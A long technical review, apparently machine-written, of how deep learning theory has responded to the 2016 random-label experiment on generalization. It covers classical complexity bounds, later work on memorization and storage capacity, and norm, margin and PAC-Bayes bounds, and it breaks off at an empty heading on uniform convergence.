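# Responses to "Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization"

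## The random-label experiment and what its authors claimed

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match a set of labelled examples, such as pictures labelled "dog" or "truck". Matching these examples has little value in itself, because their labels are already known. People build these networks to label new pictures, and success on such new data is called generalization.

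In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) argued that the theories of the day could not explain why large networks generalize. Their main evidence was that standard image classifiers trained on random labels fitted those labels almost perfectly. The paper won a best paper award in 2017 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. About ten years later, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong was titled *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, which its writer admits is "a bit of an exaggeration".

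### What the classical theory expects

Training error is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples from the same source that it was not trained on. The generalization gap (which Zhang and colleagues call generalization error) is the difference between the two.

Classical reasoning about the gap starts from the class of functions that the network could compute under some setting of its parameters. If this class contains a perfect match for any possible labels, then a perfect match for the actual labels is guaranteed to exist, and finding one gives no reason to expect success on new data. In a small class, a perfect match would be very unlikely unless the labels follow a pattern that the function has captured.

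Theorists formalize this idea as uniform convergence, a guarantee that, with high probability, training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once, and therefore for whichever function training returns. For a finite class $H$ and $n$ examples, the gap between the two errors is then at most of order $\sqrt{\log|H|/n}$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, sets out this standard result.

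A network has infinitely many parameter settings, so bounds based on counting functions do not apply. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the count with the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes/no labels. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. With VC dimension $d$, the guaranteed gap is roughly $\sqrt{d \log n / n}$, which is useless once $d$ is as large as $n$. For neural networks, the worst-case VC bounds grow at least as fast as the number of parameters, so they are often vacuous (they allow an error rate of 100% or more) when a network is overparameterized, meaning it has more parameters than training examples.

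Rademacher complexity measures richness on the particular sample at hand. Flip a coin for each example $x_i$ to get a sign $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, search the class for the function whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average the agreement over many rounds of coin flips:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

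The score is 0 for a class with a single function, because coin flips match its outputs half the time, and 1, the maximum, for a class of $\pm 1$-valued functions that can match every pattern. The resulting bound on true error is the sum of the training error, a multiple of this score, and a term that shrinks as $n$ grows.

Uniform stability is a property of the training procedure and does not depend on the size of the class. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, called a procedure uniformly stable to degree $\beta$ if removing any one example from any training set changes the resulting model's loss, on any possible example, by at most $\beta$. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, used a version that replaces an example instead of removing it, and applied it to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains a network by small corrections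 computed from a few examples at a time.

If we replace one training example with a fresh one and retrain, the loss on the old example changes by at most the stability constant $\epsilon$. The old example is now new data for the retrained model. Averaging over all examples therefore shows that the gap between the expected training loss and the expected loss on new data is at most $\epsilon$.

Researchers in 2016 already knew that neural networks are flexible, since results on their high VC dimension went back to the 1990s. The hope was that SGD, perhaps with some added regularization, kept networks within a small, well-behaved subset of the functions they could represent. The set of functions a network can reach through training is called its effective capacity, and the random-label experiment was a way to probe it.

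### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained the same network twice, once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data in which each image had a random label that stayed fixed throughout training. The random labels have no relationship to the images, so one would expect training on them to stall, or at least to slow down a great deal.

They trained networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR10 they tried reduced versions of two image networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two plain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are not designed specifically for images. The accuracies below are percentages from runs without explicit regularization, the constraints practitioners usually add to limit fitting.

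| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

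Test accuracy on random labels is necessarily at chance. Replacing the true labels with random ones, and changing nothing else, widened small Inception's gap between training and test accuracy from about 14 percentage points to about 90. The MLPs fit the true labels as perfectly as Inception does but misclassify about half of the test images, so the gap among networks that fit the real data perfectly ranged from 14 to 49 points, depending on the architecture.

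On ImageNet, the full-size Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels with the settings chosen for the true labels and no retuning. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, by what Zhang and colleagues call a small constant factor. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* puts that factor at 1.5 to 3.5 on CIFAR10.

Other variants altered the images instead of the labels. One applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every image, another gave each image its own random rearrangement, and a third replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the real data. The networks still fitted their training sets. They began to converge sooner on independently scrambled pixels and pure noise than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images are further apart than two photographs of cats.

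The team also varied the fraction of corrupted labels in steps from none to all. Training error reached zero every time, while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At the intermediate levels, the networks therefore fitted the wrong labels but still learned something useful from the right ones. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues examined the order in which networks do this.

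### What this does to the bounds

The experiment closely matches the definition of Rademacher complexity. In a two-class version of the task, each label $\sigma_i$ is set to $+1$ or $-1$ by coin flip. If training finds a function $h$ with $h(x_i) = \sigma_i$ for every example, each product $\sigma_i h(x_i)$ equals 1, and so does their average. No function can do better, so the supremum for that draw is 1. If the same happens for nearly every draw, the expectation is also close to 1, and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. Zhang and colleagues used ten and a thousand classes, but they considered the step to two classes straightforward.

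The argument also applies to the smaller class of functions that SGD can reach, because SGD found the functions that fit the random labels. It does not rule out measures that depend on the labels or on the particular network that training produced.

Uniform stability fails for a related reason. Its constant $\epsilon$ must hold for every possible training set, labels included, so the same value applies to CIFAR10 with true labels and with random ones. With random labels the gap is about 90 points, and $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the expected gap, so it must be at least about 0.9 for this training procedure if loss counts mistakes. The bound for the true labels is therefore also at least about 90 points, though the actual gap was 14.

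This was awkward for Hardt and colleagues, two of whom, Hardt and Recht, were also on Zhang's team. They had concluded that a model which SGD trains in a reasonable amount of time will have a small gap, but the models in the experiment fitted random labels in only a few times the usual training time. The result doesn't contradict their theorem, which, for losses like those of neural networks, requires small steps and allows the number of steps to grow only slightly faster than the number of examples. Practical training makes many more passes over the data than that. But the experiment did undercut the theorem's use as an explanation of practice. Weaker notions of stability do take the labels into account, and the weakest is equivalent to the gap itself, but Zhang and colleagues noted that researchers had found it hard to use effectively.

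### The two-layer construction

A handful of training runs cannot check every labelling of 50,000 images. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a proof that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. The network computes

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a, x\rangle - b_j,\, 0\}$$

The vector $a$ supplies $d$ weights, and the thresholds $b_j$ and output weights $w_j$ supply $n$ each. We can choose $a$ so that projecting the points onto it gives $n$ different numbers, which we sort and label $x_1, \dots, x_n$. We can then choose thresholds so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$. The first hidden unit is active on all the points, the second on all but the first point, and so on down to the last unit, which is active only on the last point. The matrix of these activations is triangular with no zeros on its diagonal,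 so it is invertible and, for any labels, some set of output weights fits them.

For CIFAR10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the formula gives 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but only the experiments give evidence on whether SGD would find them. The theorem also implies nothing about how the fitted function behaves on new points.

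A network needs at least on the order of $n$ parameters to fit any labels on $n$ arbitrary distinct points, according to results collected in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026). The 2016 construction is therefore close to the best possible when $d$ is much smaller than $n$. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proved that about $\sqrt{n}$ parameters suffice, up to logarithmic factors, if the points keep some minimum distance from each other and the weights may have very many digits. Under those conditions, a network can fit any labels with far fewer parameters than examples.

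### Turning the regularizers off

If the class of functions is too rich, a regularizer might confine training to a manageable part of it. The team tested three regularizers: weight decay, which penalizes large weights; dropout, which randomly switches off units during training; and data augmentation, which adds cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images.

Random cropping and weight decay made little difference on CIFAR10. Small Inception scored 89.05% on test images with both and 85.75% with neither. Removing batch normalization, a rescaling step inside the network that often improves generalization as a side effect, lowered its test accuracy by another 3 to 4 points.

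The ImageNet results were less clear-cut. Inception V3's top-1 test accuracy (how often its first guess is right) was 77.84% with all three regularizers, 72.95% with augmentation alone, and 59.80% with none. Training accuracy rose from 92.18% with all three to 99.53% with none, so the gap between training and test accuracy widened from about 14 points to about 40. Stopping the unregularized run at its best point would have raised test accuracy only to 63.16%. Zhang and colleagues stressed how far 59.80% is from the 0.1% of random guessing, and argued that changing the architecture helps more than regularization does. That is fair if generalizing means beating chance by a wide margin, but a 40-point gap is not the small gap they set out to explain.

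Regularizers mostly did not prevent the networks from fitting random labels. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. On CIFAR10, small Inception and the larger MLP fitted 100% of the random labels with weight decay. Small Inception exceeded 99% even with data augmentation, though this required a different weight decay setting and more passes over the data.

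AlexNet was the exception. With weight decay at its default strength, it failed to converge on random labels. The same network with the same weight decay reached 100% training accuracy and 77.36% test accuracy on the true labels, so here an ordinary regularizer did prevent the network from fitting random labels while letting it fit true ones. This is only one network at one setting, and the failure may have come from the optimization rather than from a limit on what the network could fit. Still, the result fits poorly with the paper's statement that regularization leaves the phenomenon "qualitatively unaffected".

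### The claims

Zhang and colleagues made six claims in 2016 that later work has tested:

1. Deep neural networks easily fit random labels.
2. Training on random labels takes only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones.
3. VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability do not explain why these networks generalize.
4. Explicit regularization may help, but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap.
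5. Minimum norm, the preference for small weights that SGD shows in their analysis of linear models, is "only a very small piece of the generalization story".
6. Nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

A revised version of the paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in March 2021. It has a new introduction, a Rademacher argument restated in terms of losses, and a short survey of work since 2016. It keeps the experiments but describes them as ruling out "several standard generalization bounds", whereas the original named all three measures in claim 3. It also omits the sentence on which claim 6 is based.

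## The view that networks learn patterns before they memorize

The random-label experiment showed that networks can fit labels that follow no pattern, but it left open how they fit real data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) argued that they do so mainly by learning patterns that many examples share. If networks memorized real data by brute force, all examples should be about equally hard to fit, just as a lookup table stores an odd-looking cat as easily as a typical one. The team looked for signs that some examples are harder to fit than others. They did not formally define memorization and used the word for whatever networks do when they train on noise.

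### Why a useful measure must depend on the data

Arpit and colleagues first made the idea of effective capacity precise. Let $\mathcal{A}$ stand for an architecture together with a training procedure, such as a particular network that trains for 100 epochs (passes over the data) at a fixed learning rate. Its effective capacity is

$$EC(\mathcal{A}) = \bigcup_{\mathcal{D}} \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$$

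Here $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$ is the set of functions that training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ could return, and the union is over every possible dataset, including randomly labelled ones. This union is the same whether we train on true labels or random ones, so no measure of it alone can explain why the generalization gaps differ so much. Arpit and colleagues therefore wanted a notion of capacity that depends on the training data.

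### Real data against noise

The team used CIFAR10 and MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. It compared the real data with two noisy versions, one with random labels on real images and one with Gaussian noise in place of the images.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a multilayer perceptron for one epoch 100 times, each time with new starting weights and a new order of examples. They counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it got many examples right almost every time and many others wrong almost every time. On noise images, the counts varied about as much as they would by chance if every example were equally hard. On real images with random labels, the counts varied in a way that equal difficulty could not explain, which is a hint that the network was using some shared patterns even there.

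Another experiment measured how much the loss would change if a training example $x$ had been slightly different. This loss sensitivity is the size of the gradient $\|\partial \mathcal{L}_t / \partial x\|_1$, averaged over training, where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss after $t$ updates. On real data a few examples had high sensitivity, while on random data nearly all did. A difference remained even when every image had its own class and the network had to tell them all apart. But the network had only two layers of 16 units and was trained on 1,000 shrunken images of digits, so this is weak evidence about large models.

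### From simple functions to complex ones

To follow the complexity of the function during training, Arpit and colleagues devised the critical sample ratio. It works as follows:

1. Take an image from the validation set, which the network does not train on.
2. Consider all the images that differ from it by at most a small amount $r$ in every pixel. The team used 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, which nobody would notice.
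3. Search these near-copies for one that the network puts in a different class. The search follows the gradient, with some random noise so that it does not get stuck where the gradient is zero.
4. If the search succeeds, the image is critical, because a boundary between two classes runs close to it.

The ratio is the share of images that are critical. A high ratio means that many decision boundaries pass through the region where the data lie, and that the function is complex. On CIFAR10, the ratio rose gradually and then levelled off for both real data and noise, but it was much higher for noise.

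The team then randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels. Validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. The critical sample ratio rose steeply during that later phase. Zhang's team had already found that networks fit the wrong labels and still learn from the right ones, and this result shows that they learn from the right ones first.

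A similar order appears in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) found that the training time a model needs to produce good samples does not depend on the size of the training set, while the time until it starts to memorize grows in proportion to that size. With more data, there is therefore a longer period in which training can stop before memorization starts.

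### How long noise takes to fit

Zhang and colleagues had described several properties of training as "largely unaffected" by random labels, and had claimed that such labels lengthen training only by a small constant factor. The review *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) repeated the second claim, although Arpit and colleagues had found in 2017 that the factor depends on the amount of data. They counted the epochs needed to reach 100% training accuracy, and adding examples lengthened training much more when the inputs were noise. The network has to store each new noise example, whereas it can fit most new real ones with patterns it has already learned.

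That experiment randomized the inputs, so it bears only indirectly on random labels. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured how long small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) take to learn random labels. The time depended almost entirely on $f$, the information in the labels as a fraction of what the model can store, and grew exponentially with it, to roughly $12.07\,e^{11.1f}$ epochs. The formula gives about 15 epochs at $f = 0.018$ and about 3,600 at $f = 0.513$, the ends of the range they tested. The CIFAR10 networks of 2016 had 24 to 35 parameters per training image, so the small factor may be partly due to their spare capacity.

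Song and Ye also found cases where the order reverses. They trained transformers on division modulo a prime number, a task with an exact rule. Smaller models learned the rule without first memorizing the training examples, even when they had the capacity to memorize them. Larger models often memorized first and generalized later, a delay known as grokking. The model size at which fitting random labels becomes faster than learning the rule roughly predicted where the delay began, but was about 48% too high. The order therefore depends on which process is faster. Learning patterns usually is, but larger models memorize faster.

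### What dropout changes, and what stays

Arpit and colleagues also trained networks on real and randomly labelled CIFAR10 with regularizers of varying strength. Dropout could greatly slow the fitting of random labels with little loss of validation accuracy on real data. It worked best of the regularizers, especially in combination with adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the network. This agrees with the one exception in the 2016 tests, where AlexNet with weight decay learned the true labels but not the random ones.

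These results do not contradict the finding that networks can fit random labels, and Arpit and colleagues agreed that traditional learning theory cannot explain why networks generalize. They corrected the paper's account of how much noise changes training, and they narrowed its claim about regularization. Networks can generalize without a regularizer, but a well-chosen one hinders fitting noise more than fitting real data. Arpit and colleagues were still unsure why training finds solutions that generalize.

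### Gradients that add up

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, proposed a mechanism. Gradient descent moves the weights along the average of the gradients of individual examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i(w_t)$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples, $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Gradients add up when many examples require the same change, but an example whose gradient has nothing in common with the others contributes only $1/m$ of that gradient.

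Their toy case is a linear model with six weights and four training examples. Each example has a private feature that no other example has, and in the "real" dataset all four also share a sixth feature that predicts the label. The average gradient is then proportional to $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, 0, 1)$, so the weight on the shared feature grows four times as fast as the weights on the private ones. The private features are enough to fit the data perfectly, and they are the only way to fit the "random" dataset, which lacks the shared feature. Removing one example hardly affects the shared feature's weight, so this is a version of the stability argument that depends on the data.

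To measure the effect in real networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski defined coherence as

$$\alpha = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|g\|^2\right]}$$

Multiplied by $m$, it estimates how many examples each example helps at a given step, counting itself. This number is 1 if all the gradients are at right angles, $m$ if they are identical, and 2.5 in the "real" toy dataset. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and measured the number on 50,000 examples. It peaked at about 40 for ImageNet and usually stayed below 5 for noise images.

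Chatterjee and Zielinski also changed how the network was trained. Instead of averaging the gradients of three small batches, they took the median for each weight, which discards a gradient that appears in only one batch. When noise replaced half the images, the network fitted the real images but not the noise, whereas with ordinary averaging it fitted both. On ordinary ImageNet, however, the gap between training and test accuracy only fell from 47.15 to 43.34 points. The mechanism therefore explains the difference between noise and real data better than it explains the size of the gap on real data. Chatterjee and Zielinski call the generalization bound they derived from coherence "extremely loose". The coherence measure can also mislead. In AlexNet it reached 40 on noise too, and only a layer-by-layer breakdown showed that the gradients in the first layer were unrelated.

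Coherence better explains what makes an example easy. A network that had learned the hard ImageNet examples classified only 17% of the easy ones correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on other easy examples. If training moved from simple functions to complex ones, the first network should have handled the easy examples as well. Easy examples seem to be those that have a lot in common with the rest of the training set.

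### What a network learns from random labels

Training on real images with random labels is only partly memorization, though Arpit and colleagues treated training on noise as the model case of it. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained VGG16, another image network, on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with random labels, and then on 25,000 different images. The second round was often faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were real or random. Larger weights from the first round don't fully explain the speedup, because the team scaled the weights back before the second.

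The labels were random, so the benefit must have come from the images. Maennel and colleagues proved, for Gaussian inputs, that training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights, on average, with the main directions in which the inputs vary. They then drew new random filters with the same covariance as the trained ones. In a small network, these filters gave nearly all of the speed-up.

In some settings, the first round of training slowed the second. Units in the later layers had become so specialized that many stopped responding to new images. Final test accuracy on real labels was also lower in the team's main example, even where training was faster.

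### Rare examples

A different challenge to the contrast between learning and memorizing came from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, who argued that the best possible accuracy can require memorization. He defined it for a single label, by comparing models trained with and without the example:

$$\text{mem}_i = p_i(S) - p_i(S^{\setminus i})$$

$S$ is the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same set without example $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that a model trained on the set in brackets gives example $i$ its training label. A label scores high if the model predicts it only after training on it. The average score equals the generalization gap in expectation, so small Inception's two runs correspond to averages of about 0.14 on true labels and 0.9 on random ones.

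Feldman pictured each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as one species of bird seen from one angle. Many of them appear only once in a dataset of $n$ examples. If such a subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of the data, similar cases will turn up later and memorizing its one example pays off. If it is far rarer, memorizing gains almost nothing. The learner cannot tell from one example which case it is in, so its best policy is to memorize both, and sometimes wrong labels as well. In the simplest version of his model,

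$$\text{error} \geq \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{one-off examples the model gets wrong}]$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, the $i$-th most common having a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs, and failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to a best possible error of about 15%.

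Feldman's argument works only if rare subpopulations make up a sizeable part of the data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) gives 5–10% as an example. The argument also yields only a lower bound on error, so it explains why a good learner might have to fit everything but not why doing so works. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) objected that Feldman gave no conditions under which learning is sure to succeed.

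Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the idea on images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Zhang was also the lead author of the 2016 paper. Leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained ResNet-50 models on random 70% subsets of the data, 2,000 for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR10, but with 100 classes). They then compared the models trained with a given example to those trained without it.

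About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random examples. The difference is modest, and removing so many images at once also removes any patterns they share.

The evidence from individual pairs of training and test images is stronger. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which memorizing the training image clearly raised accuracy on the test image. These pairs involved 888 test images, 8.88% of the test set, and 774 of those were each paired with only one training image. Removing the paired training images lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.54-point drop on the whole test set. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates because of how the images were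 collected, but more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects and mostly showed different but similar-looking scenes.

Feldman and Zhang pointed out that Arpit's team had used "memorization" to mean fitting an entire randomly labelled dataset. Even with regularizers, those networks fitted many random labels and nearly all of the real ones, so the dropout result does not show that a network can reach its best accuracy without memorizing individual labels. Feldman's argument is also compatible with "patterns first", since a network can learn the common patterns early and the rare cases later. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the field's definitions of memorization are inconsistent and sometimes contradictory.

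### How much language models can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data to measure memorization in *How much do language models memorize?*. They defined memorization as the number of bits by which access to a model shortens the description of its training data. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens (units of text), with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every sequence contains exactly $64 \times \log_2 2048 = 704$ bits, and there is no pattern to learn, so any information the model has about a sequence must be memorized.

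As the datasets grew, the total amount the models stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits only raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83. On real text, models stored details of individual samples until they reached capacity. With more data than that, they stored fewer of these details and generalized better. The team also observed double descent at this point.

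Large language models are far past that point. Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while the text takes up about 7 terabytes. Such a model can hold at most a tiny fraction of its data word for word, whereas the image classifiers of 2016 had room for every label in their training sets.

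Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. Song and Ye got about 0.785 for random labels in their small transformers. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on stored facts, of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when each appears 100 times. These figures measure effective capacity in Arpit's sense, which depends on the training procedure as well as the network.

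A network can learn general patterns even from random text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an already trained language model. In one case, training an adapter on random sequences cut the description length of random sequences it had never seen from 1,068 bits to about 840. The adapter had learned what random tokens look like in general, but had not yet brought any training sequence below 704 bits, the threshold for counting memorization.

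## The view that finer complexity measures can explain generalization

The random-label experiment rules out explanations of generalization that measure everything a network could learn, but a measure of the particular network that training produces could still explain it. If one copy of small Inception is trained on true labels and another on random labels, both can fit their training sets perfectly and still have very different weights. Some quantity computed from those weights might be small for the copy that generalizes and large for the other.

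In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) explained how a finer complexity measure could make the classical argument work for deep networks. One computes the complexity of the trained network and then considers only networks that are no more complex. If this restricted class is small enough, training error and true error must be close for every network in it, even though the full class can fit any labels.

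They listed several things that a good measure must do, and Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, added others. Together they come to this:

- The measure yields a guarantee on the error, preferably one that is not vacuous.
- It is larger for random labels than for true ones, and grows with the share of wrong labels.
- The resulting bound shrinks as the training set grows, at the same rate as the actual gap.
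- It falls when a wider network generalizes better.
- Among networks that fit the same data perfectly, it is lower for those with lower test error.
- It applies to the network that SGD found, without modifications.

In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no bound that did all of this.

### Norms and sharpness

Many candidate measures are norms, which measure the size of the weights. A norm means little by itself, because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every score by ten and changes no classification. Training also keeps enlarging the weights after the network has fitted every training example, because the usual loss keeps falling as the scores grow. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore took into account the margin, the amount by which a network's score for the correct class exceeds its highest score for any other class. They used the margin that 95% of the training examples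 exceed, so that a few odd images could not determine the result.

The team trained VGG networks on subsets of CIFAR10 and compared four norms relative to the margin. Two of them were path norms, which multiply the weights along each route from an input to an output and add up the products. All four measures were higher for random labels than for true ones, and the difference widened with larger training sets, as it should if networks have to store random labels one by one.

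In another test, the networks learned 10,000 correctly labelled images together with a varying number of randomly labelled ones. They all fitted the 10,000 perfectly, but test error and the norms both rose with the number of random labels.

The measures were worse at explaining the effect of width. A two-layer network with 32 hidden units could fit MNIST, yet wider networks generalized better. The norms fell as width increased to 128 units. Beyond that, some rose, and the others stopped explaining the improvement once the team included the layer-width factors that the bounds require.

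Sharpness, a different kind of candidate, measures how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly. Among small networks, those trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true ones, the opposite of what we would expect if sharpness explained generalization. Merely rescaling the weights also changes sharpness. Combining sharpness with a norm worked better, but this also failed to explain the improvement beyond 128 units.

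### The margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that combines the size of the weights with the margin. With high probability, for every network and every margin $\gamma > 0$,

$$\text{true error} \le \hat{R}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\, R}{\gamma\, n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here $\hat{R}_\gamma$ is at most the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less, $\|X\|_2$ is the overall size of the $n$ inputs, and $R$ is the network's spectral complexity. For the usual activation functions,

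$$R = \Big(\prod_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i (d_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

The spectral norm $s_i$ of layer $i$ is the most that its weight matrix can stretch any input, so the product limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input. The sum is a correction factor in which $d_i$ is the distance between the layer's weights and a reference matrix chosen in advance (zero, for AlexNet), summed over the layer's units. The number of parameters enters only through logarithms.

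The proof replaces each layer with the nearest entry in a finite list of coarse versions. Later layers amplify the rounding errors, and the margin determines how large the error can get before the final classification changes. A short list is therefore enough for a network with a large margin and little amplification, and the classical bound for small function classes applies.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea on AlexNet without regularizers. On CIFAR10, the raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after they divided the margins by $R\,\|X\|_2/n$, those for random labels were clearly smaller. The normalized margins settled during training even though the weights kept growing. MNIST had much larger normalized margins than CIFAR10, as expected for an easier dataset. But CIFAR-100 with its true labels looked as hard as CIFAR10 with random ones. They found this consistent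 with the high test error on CIFAR-100, but the comparison seems too pessimistic, since a network trained on CIFAR-100 can classify new images better than chance, which is impossible when the labels are random.

The evidence from Bartlett and colleagues is correlational. They used their bound to compare datasets, not to compute an error rate, and its $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. They also had no proof that SGD finds networks with large margins. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) evaluated the leading norm-based bounds of the time on networks trained with SGD and found that the results were vacuous.

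### A bound with a number

Dziugaite and Roy obtained actual error rates from a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers a distribution over networks instead of a single one. Before seeing the data, we fix a distribution $P$ over the weights. After training, we choose another distribution $Q$, and each prediction uses a network freshly drawn from it. The price of $Q$ is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $P$, a measure of how much information it takes to get from one to the other. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $m$ training examples, every $Q$ satisfies

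$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat{e}\,\|\,e) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log(m/\delta)}{m-1}$$

where $\hat{e}$ and $e$ are the average training error and average true error of networks drawn from $Q$, and

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side of the bound is a budget, and the guaranteed error is the largest $e$ that stays within it.

The idea was that SGD finds good solutions when they are surrounded by many others that are nearly as good. $Q$ can then be broad, and a broad distribution adds less to the bound because it specifies the weights less precisely. Dziugaite and Roy centred $P$ on the random starting weights. They started $Q$ at the SGD solution, gave each weight its own amount of Gaussian noise, and adjusted $Q$'s centre and noise to minimize the bound.

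Their task was a two-class version of MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9 and 55,000 training images. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 parameters, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The KL divergence is 5,144. Dividing it by the number of examples and adding the small logarithmic terms gives a budget of about 0.094.
2. Networks drawn from $Q$ misclassify 2.8% of the training images on average.
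3. The error rate $e$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\,\|\,e) = 0.094$ is 16.1%, and this is the bound.

The bound is nearly five times the measured test error of 3.4%, but it is still far from vacuous. A bound computed from the best known upper limit on this network's VC dimension would guarantee nothing, because that limit was 26 million, hundreds of times the number of examples.

With random labels, the KL divergence rose to 201,131, which makes the budget about 3.66 and the bound vacuous. A complexity measure needs to behave this way to explain the 2016 experiment, and the same procedure produces this result without using any information about which labels are random.

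The theorem bounds the error of the randomized network. It does not bound the error of the original network individually, although that network had a lower test error, 1.8%, and its weights stayed well within the region that $Q$ covers. The held-out images give a tighter guarantee, about 3% error, so the bound is useful not as a certificate but as evidence that the region around the SGD solution is large enough to account for much of the network's success in generalizing. Across six architectures with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3% and tended to rise with network size, while test error hardly changed.

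### The case against uniform convergence

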